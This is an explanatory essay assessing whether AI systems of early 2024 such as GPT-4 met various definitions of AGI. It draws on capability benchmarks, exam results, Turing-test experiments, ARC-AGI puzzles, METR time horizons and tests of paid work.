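Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and mental speed below it, and dozens of narrow skills below those. A standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built ten domains from the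 rest. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | everything from single letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
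| Working memory | holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling ideas fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
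| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. Two of these were sight and hearing, because Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a model that had neither. It also scored zero for memory storage, because it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored zero for memory storage too.

The zero for reasoning is more debatable. This domain includes drawing conclusions from premises, finding the rule behind a pattern, working out what another person knows, and planning a trip around fixed dates. It also includes a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-4's ability here negligible. But GPT-4 had solved some unfamiliar problems for Bubeck's team at Microsoft, such as how to stack nine eggs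 and a laptop, so it could sometimes reason successfully about something new. Since the published scores are whole numbers, the zero is better read as "too little to earn a point".

Different graders could also reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't tie the definition to a fixed set of questions. They want people to use the best tests available and to judge for themselves whether a grade is reasonable. The definition should therefore go out of date more slowly than a benchmark, but the 27% has an unknown margin of error.

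That score is also too low for the systems of early 2024 that accepted images, audio or very long documents. Nobody appears to have scored these systems, but GPT-5's results allow a generous estimate. A system with GPT-4's abilities plus everything GPT-5 could do with images, sound and long documents would score 4 points more than GPT-4 for visual processing, 6 more for auditory processing, 2 more for working memory and 1 more for reading. Its total would be 40%, still with no points for reasoning or memory storage.

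Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a person who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a university degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably score less. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing measures, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people, so nobody knows whether GPT-5's 57% is far below an ordinary adult's score or fairly close to it. The verdict on GPT-4 is safer, because an ordinary adult would certainly score above zero in all four domains where GPT-4 scored zero.

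Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom also co-wrote the levels paper, propose a way to get the missing comparison. They would give the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The tests would cover ten abilities, some of them different from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. For each ability, they would report the percentage of people the system beat.

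This standard is easier to meet than the one in the levels paper, because it compares systems with the average adult rather than the average skilled adult. But a single weakness matters more, because the levels paper requires a given performance only on most tasks, whereas Burnell and colleagues think a serious weakness in any one of the ten abilities would probably leave a system unable to do some things most people can. They have so far published profiles only of hypothetical systems, but GPT-4 would very probably have fallen below the average adult in learning and memory.

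### What an average can hide

Adding up the domain scores has another problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90% in total but zero for memory storage, which would leave it with something like severe amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total.

For example, suppose two systems take tests of four abilities. One scores 70 on every test, and the other scores 90 on three tests and 10 on the fourth. Both average 70, although the second system can barely do something that the first does fairly well.

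Other kinds of average give more weight to weak scores. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. The harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 |

If the lowest score were zero instead of 10, the geometric mean would be zero, however good the other three scores were.

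Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this idea to the published scores. All three averages belong to one family, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p is a number that sets how much a strong score can make up for a weak one:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. Rather than choose a single value of p, Fourati averaged M(p) over the range from −1 to 1. This lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (its total in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*) to 24%.

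These lower figures are not very reliable. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and the formula is undefined for negative p. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth, and GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because of this constant. A constant a thousand times smaller would be no less reasonable and would give 8%. The overall figure of 24% therefore also depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

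The score also depends on how finely we divide up the abilities. In an appendix, Fourati takes geometric means within each domain, and GPT-4's score for reading and writing drops from 60% to about 2%, because it got no credit for working with individual letters. That figure greatly understates GPT-4's ability to read and write, since it could write clear essays and got full marks for doing so.

Fourati defends the 7% partly by noting that GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale, and benchmark designers can lower scores by choosing harder questions.

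Fourati is right that an ordinary average lets GPT-4's knowledge of history make up for its inability to remember a conversation. But the strict averages penalize a missing ability too heavily. A blind person would score close to zero for visual processing, and a person with severe amnesia would score close to zero for memory storage, yet we don't usually say that such people lack general intelligence. They might be unable to do certain jobs, however, and severe amnesia rules out most jobs. How much a missing ability should count depends on whether we want to know if a system is intelligent or what work it could do. The choice of average doesn't change the verdict on the systems of early 2024, which fall far short of 100% on every one.

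Scores for newer models would show whether the gaps have closed, but nobody appears to have published any. In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In his 2026 blog post *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would still not reach 100% in every domain.

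### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems of early 2024 didn't meet this definition, regardless of the quality of their work, because they weren't highly autonomous. GPT-4 acted only when a user prompted it, could not reliably operate a computer and could not continue a job from one day to the next.

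The definition also requires high performance. Morris and colleagues think it fits their Level 4, Exceptional AGI, which requires a system to match the top 1% of skilled adults at most tasks. GPT-4 would still fail if "outperform humans" meant only beating the typical worker.

It is less clear whether physical work counts. Plumbing is economically valuable, so on a plain reading it counts. But OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that the company meant only work that doesn't need a body. GPT-4 fails on either reading, but the answer could matter a great deal for a later system that does office work very well.

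Definitions based on work also raise the question of whether AI must already be doing the work or only be capable of it. Morris and colleagues prefer to require only capability, because laws or customs may keep a capable system out of a job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes a stricter view of the evidence in testing the claim that current language models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, it concludes that whether the models meet economic definitions is indeterminate, because there was no evidence that AI was replacing workers.

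That seems too cautious for the systems of early 2024. We would need employment figures to show that a system could replace most workers, but we can tell that GPT-4 couldn't because it lacked abilities that most jobs require, such as remembering what happened last week.

A July 2026 test gives some idea of the quality of early 2024 systems' office work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports several models' results on 615 business questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64% under the standard scoring rule but only 13% when the researchers counted only complete answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88% and 51%. GPT-4 Turbo's large drop fits many users' experience that it produced plausible work someone else had to finish. But the leaderboards include no human scores, and answering questions is only part of a job, so the test is limited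 evidence of whether the model could outperform people at work.

Newer models provide stronger evidence that GPT-4 didn't meet OpenAI's definition. Todd took the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and concluded that the models of early 2026 clearly didn't meet it. They were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at learning from experience over longer periods. GPT-4 was weaker than those models, so if they didn't meet the definition, GPT-4 didn't either.

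Nilsson's employment test of 2005 is an older version of the same idea. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test is easier to meet than OpenAI's definition in one respect, because a machine can pass by doing a job acceptably even if most people do it better.

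But Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the test with general systems that people could teach, much as a firm trains a new employee, rather than with a separate machine for each job. GPT-4 had a little of this ability. A parcel company could teach it to sort complaints by having software paste the same four examples into every prompt. That works for a task that fits on a page, but not for a job that takes months to learn, because nobody could write down everything an experienced worker has picked up, and the context length would limit how much GPT-4 could read anyway. The systems of early 2024 therefore failed Nilsson's test by a wide margin, even if we count only desk jobs.

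### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so high skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Aguilera Briones summarises his alternative as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks.

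Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, but one needed five hands and the other five hundred. On Chollet's definition, the first person showed more intelligence. Learning in five hands would be much less impressive, though, if that person had spent years playing a very similar game. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for how much skill a learner gains, how different the new task is from earlier ones, and how much knowledge and experience the learner started with.

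Language models do poorly under this definition, because their training uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their learning from the prompt is also less impressive than it seems. GPT-4 needed only four examples to sort a parcel company's complaints, but its training text contained a vast number of complaints and much about how companies are organised, so the task was new only in its details. To measure learning fairly, researchers need tasks unlike anything in the training data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose, and the language models of early 2024 did badly on them.

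A defender of GPT-4 could reply that it is unfair to count a model's training against it while ignoring how much knowledge evolution built into people. Chollet's definition counts both, but nobody has a good way to measure them on the same scale, so any exact comparison of GPT-4's efficiency with a person's would be doubtful.

Chollet's definition also gives a quantity and sets no point at which a system becomes an AGI. One natural threshold would be an ordinary person's efficiency. GPT-4 was probably well below that on unfamiliar tasks, but this conclusion is less certain than the one based on jobs, because it depends on which tasks count as unfamiliar.

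### The verdicts

The table groups the main systems of early 2024 together because no published result suggests that some would meet any of these definitions while others would not. The last column gives the certainty of each verdict, which is often much higher than that of any particular score.

| Definition | What it requires | Did the systems of early 2024 meet it? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
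| Generality (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) | attempting whatever information task a user describes | yes | high, but GPT-3 arguably met it too |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) | matching an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | yes | fairly high; it is the authors' judgement, without a benchmark |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) | matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | no | high |
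| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) | matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten | no; GPT-4 scored 27%, and a generous estimate for the others is 40% | high for the verdict, low for the exact score |
| Ten abilities (Burnell and colleagues, 2026) | no official pass mark; here, matching the median adult in every ability | very probably not | fairly high, though nobody has run the tests |
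| OpenAI's charter (2018) | high autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | no | very high |
| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | doing most paid jobs acceptably, after being taught them | no | very high |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet, 2019) | no official pass mark; here, learning unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as an ordinary person | probably not | moderate; it depends on which tasks count as unfamiliar |

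## What did tests show about those systems?

Few definitions of AGI come with a test, so most verdicts on GPT-4 and its contemporaries depend on judgement. But researchers did measure these systems in other ways, and have since given some of the same tests to much stronger models.

Two problems affect almost every result. A model can pass a test because its training text contained similar questions, which makes the pass weak evidence about other tasks. It can also fail despite having the ability being tested, because of its harness, the software around it. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of ability when the questions are new, and a low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when better harnesses don't raise it.

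### Exams

GPT-4's most widely publicised result was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in much of the United States must pass to practise law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, questioned the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not document where its figure came from. Martínez found that 298 comes close to the 90th percentile only on charts for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they get lower marks. The median was about 264 in February and 282 in July. He estimated where GPT-4 would stand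 in more suitable groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile rather than the 45th for the comparison with people who passed. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got the score OpenAI had reported, but he doubted the essay score because of how the original team graded the essays. That team rejected his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

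Martínez's objection to the February figures is convincing, because any candidate looks better when compared with a group made up mostly of people retaking the exam. Morris and colleagues require a "Competent" system to match the typical skilled adult, and the closest group for testing that is people who passed. GPT-4 scored near the middle of that group on the whole exam but near the bottom on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do.

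A minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. This removed the questions OpenAI had found, but not similar ones. Martínez adds that GPT-4 was trained on so much legal text that it was effectively taking the bar exam "open-book", which people can't do.

GPT-4's other results were very uneven. It scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and in the semifinal of the US biology olympiad. But it scored below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, and between the 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature. On Leetcode, a programming practice site, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones. A system that knew a lot but reasoned much less well would produce roughly this pattern.

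GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. More recent models are tested on much harder problems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for the model, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

### Turing tests

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run several versions of it with language models. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they let members of the public play online. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled experiment with 402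 paid judges, each of whom had one conversation of up to five minutes with either a person or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's original format, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. The 126 students and 158 paid participants each acted as judge in four rounds, again with a five-minute limit. The table shows how often judges took each participant for a person. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

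| Participant | 2023, public game | 2024, one conversation | 2025, two at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% with the best prompt | 54% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | not tested | not tested | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | not tested | not tested | 36% |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | not tested | not tested | 73% |
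| Real people | 66% | 67% | 27% when paired with GPT-4.5 in character |

Jones and Bergen counted the 2024 result as a pass because GPT-4's 54% was not significantly different from 50%, the rate they would expect from guessing. But the title of their paper is too strong. Judges accepted real people 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The 2025 format avoids this problem because a judge who trusts everyone still has to choose between the person and the machine. It is also harder for the machine than the 2024 format, which is the only one GPT-4 passed. Jones and Bergen mention earlier tests like the 2025 one in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

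The 2024 results also show that the test depends little on ability. GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, although GPT-4 was much better at almost everything else. In the 2023 game, judges accepted GPT-3.5 only 20% of the time. The 2024 game had different players, but it also had a different prompt. Jones and Bergen gave both models a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. It told the model to be a sassy young person who made spelling mistakes, wasn't very knowledgeable and was bad at maths, so the model had to hide much of its ability.

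Judges mostly made small talk and cited spelling, tone and personality as reasons for their verdicts. In 2024, those who asked about logic or maths did better, identifying the other party correctly 78% of the time. An expert with an hour would probably have recognised GPT-4 as an AI easily. The test showed that GPT-4 could keep up an unfamiliar role from written instructions, which is some evidence of generality. But Jones and Bergen think a pass can only make intelligence somewhat more probable.

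Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with the models of late 2026. When AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, it could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, just after the systems of early 2024. It solved about 5% of the puzzles when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gave them to it directly.

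A better harness raised that score considerably. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the example pairs. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. GPT-4o could produce the right rule fairly often, but it needed a huge number of guesses and outside software to check them. Such an inefficient success shows little intelligence by Chollet's definition, but it does show that 5% was a poor estimate of what people could get the model to do.

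ARC Prize has since verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, came out in March 2025, and models without special training for long reasoning scored about zero. By late October 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the best score of the year to be about 96.5%. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles private to stop models from memorising them, but developers can train a model on many similar puzzles, so part of the rise may come from this training.

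ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a slow solution earns less. GPT-6 Astra's results depended on which of two harnesses it used, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports:

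| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Astra reasons privately about the game before each action. With the Standard harness, it starts the next action without that reasoning and has only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter returns the reasoning to the model at each step. When the record grows too long, the adapter summarizes it, which is called compaction. OpenAI built both features for its own products.

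OpenAI had already found this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same effect.

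Astra's score with the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Its score on the Standard harness gives the fairer comparison with other models, because every company's model gets the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol used scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

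ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished. Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. Excluding the players who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games. Astra was therefore at least as efficient as ordinary people at learning these games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

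Nobody appears to have run GPT-4 on ARC-AGI-3, but it would very probably have scored close to zero, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the official harness in 2026. A better harness could not have helped GPT-4 nearly as much as it helped Astra, because the basic version of GPT-4 could fit very little of a long game in its prompt.

### Task length and the Epoch index

Exams and puzzles consist of short questions, while most work consists of longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mainly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then have the model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

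P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, the model would succeed on a fifth of tasks four times that long.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long. METR had too few tasks of that length to give a more exact figure.

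Despite its time horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 could write a program that would take a person an hour if the task was familiar and needed no checking. It was bad at tasks with many steps, in which it had to notice its own mistakes and recover from them. The time horizon is a poor guide to ability in fields other than software, because so many of the tasks involve software. It is also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs.

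Epoch AI's index covers more subjects. The difficulty with comparing GPT-4 and Astra directly is that they have taken few of the same tests, since GPT-4's tests became too easy and Astra's would have been hopeless for GPT-4. Epoch gets round this by using the models in between, which took some of both. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows another S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

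C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates these numbers together from the published results.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, are effectively tied on this index at just over 126, so the best models gained almost nothing in that year by this measure. They gained about 40 points in the next two and a half years. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch gave Astra 167 in September 2026. The units are arbitrary and the scale includes no people, so the index measures how far models have moved but not how they compare with a skilled adult. It also has the same flaws as its benchmarks. If developers train models on questions like those in the tests, both the test scores and the index rise.

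### A threshold from 2020

People can decide after any of these tests what score would have been enough. Anthony (2020) tried to settle this in advance in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. An early version of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets four tasks and requires one unified system to do them all. The table compares these tasks with GPT-4's results.

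| Requirement | GPT-4's result | Had GPT-4 met it by early 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | 54% with ordinary judges | no |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as WinoGrande | 87.5% | no, but close |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 700 out of 800, about the 89th percentile | the score yes, the other conditions not shown |
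| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | no known attempt | not shown, and very unlikely |
| Be a single system that can, for example, explain its answers | one model took the language and maths tests and could discuss them | yes for those tasks |

The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test with expert judges, ran from 1990 to 2020, and no program passed. Metaculus later clarified that it wanted reasonably well-informed judges who were trying to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only one with an opponent. GPT-4's success with casual judges who had five minutes falls far short of Metaculus's standard.

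A Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader uses knowledge of how objects fit into each other to tell that "it" is the trophy. Researchers once expected such questions to require common sense. GPT-4 scored 2.5 percentage points below the threshold. The SAT result is harder to judge because OpenAI gave GPT-4 images only for the questions that needed them, rather than images of whole pages. OpenAI also has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check how many SAT exams it contains.

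GPT-4 therefore did not meet this definition, even though its standard for AGI is, in the question's words, "arguably somewhat lower" than that of a related question on the same site. GPT-4 fell furthest short on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A player must get through rooms full of traps and collect keys long before they are useful, which requires the kind of long, self-correcting effort that GPT-4 was worst at.

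The forecast date on Metaculus has moved both earlier and later. In early 2020, when the question opened, forecasters expected such a system in about 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast later moved to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026. By the end of October 2025 the forecast was October 2027. In June 2026 it was June 2028, and in late October 2026 it was 3 September 2027.

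Models improved greatly between October 2025 and June 2026, so it is odd that the date moved back by eight months. This may be partly because the question requires either a demonstration that a system meets the criteria or a credible statement from its developer. Developers have little reason to spend time on a 1980s Atari game or to reveal how many SAT exams they used in training. In October, the range Metaculus printed beside the date began on 23 September 2026, about a month in the past, so forecasters evidently thought a qualifying system might already exist.

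A threshold fixed early can still measure the wrong thing, and people still have to use judgement in applying it. If they disagree about whether a system qualifies, the rules call for a vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses.

### What the later scores imply about 2024

The later results make it hard to argue that the systems of early 2024 performed at a high level by any standard that includes long tasks or unfamiliar problems. People at the time could still wonder whether bad prompts and harnesses caused most of GPT-4's failures, and GPT-4o's improvement on ARC-AGI-1 shows that they caused some. But Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is hundreds of times as long as GPT-4's, and better harnesses alone would be very unlikely to close that gap.

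Performing worse than another system does not make a system less general. A ten-year-old would do worse than an adult on nearly every test in this section, but nobody would conclude that the child's intelligence is narrow. Similarly, losing to Astra did not make GPT-4 a narrow system. It could sit a law exam, write a program and pretend to be a sassy young person, and OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks.

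The comparison with a child is generous to GPT-4 in one way, because GPT-4 did not keep learning as a child does. The low ARC-AGI-1 scores are also some evidence about generality, since they suggest that these models did much worse on tasks unlike anything in their training text. How much that matters depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require only that a model can attempt a task, and a model that scores 5% has done that. On Morris and colleagues' definition, GPT-4 is general across a narrower range of tasks as the required score rises, and we can't determine from test results what score to require.

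## Can a system be general and still fail at most jobs?

The strongest objection to the claim that AGI had arrived by early 2024 is that the models could not hold a job. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually start work at a law firm, and someone who does well in a biology olympiad can usually learn to work in a laboratory. GPT-4 did well on both tests but could not have held either job. If general intelligence is what lets people go from passing exams to doing the work, GPT-4 didn't seem to have it.

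Exam results are better evidence of what a person can do than of what a language model can do, because people who have one ability tend to have others. A candidate who can analyse a contract can almost certainly also notice that a page is missing and ask a colleague for help, while a language model may only be able to analyse the contract. So the objection is right that GPT-4's exam results were poor evidence that it could work as a lawyer. Whether its failure at work also shows that it wasn't general depends on why it failed.

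### Jaggedness and its causes

Researchers call an AI system "jagged" when it is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others that people find no harder. GPT-4's uneven exam results showed that it was jagged. The models of late 2026 are much better overall but still jagged. Researchers have proposed several causes.

A language model stops learning when its training ends. New employees are often not much use in their first week, but firms hire them because they improve. A model can keep notes, but its weights stay the same. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) directly tests whether notes are enough. Epoch had several models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure, complicated card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, could write down what they learned, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count.

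GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played no better at the end than at the start. They remained far below an experienced player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. They tried few decks of cards, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped more. The models were apparently better at following good advice than at learning from their own mistakes. Epoch had not yet measured how quickly ordinary people improve at the game. It published these results before GPT-6 Astra came out.

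A related cause is weak memory within a single long task. When a job outgrows the model's context length, the harness has to drop or summarize earlier material, and details are lost. Better software can fix some of this. For example, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness.

The third proposed cause is that developers train models most heavily on work that a machine can grade. Since late 2024, they have trained models by having them attempt many problems, checking the answers with software, and adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works well for a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. It is much harder for deciding which of three projects to cancel, because nobody can score the decision within seconds, and sometimes nobody ever finds out whether it was right.

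*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Scores can then rise faster than the models' usefulness at work.

Easy grading only partly explains why AI does well at some tasks and badly at others. GPT-4's abilities were already very uneven before developers trained models on automatically graded tasks on a large scale. In OpenAI's own figures for late 2026, agents did badly at writing some kinds of code, although code is among the easiest work to check automatically. The amount of private background knowledge a task requires may matter as much as whether software can grade the result.

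### Two tests of paid work

In 2025, researchers published two large tests based on paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, including lawyers, nurses, estate agents and film editors. It includes only occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied their own finished versions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the professional's, without being told which was which.

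*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses samples of past work bought from freelancers. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements, video games and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

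| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with 220 used for the published comparison | 240 projects |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Main kinds of work left out | physical work, communication with other people, tasks that need unwritten knowledge or a firm's own software | physical work, dealing with clients, work whose results take months to appear |
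| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The percentages are the share of tasks on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on about six in seven GDPval tasks but on one in sixteen freelance projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the GDPval score.

Much of this gap comes from the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to cover the many freelance jobs outside writing, research and programming, which often require professional design software and good visual judgement. GDPval also supplies all the information a task needs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is, and they found that models did worse when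 given less context. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the models also seemed to do worse in many occupations where people slowly build connections, guess what a client really wants, or make judgements that go beyond the data.

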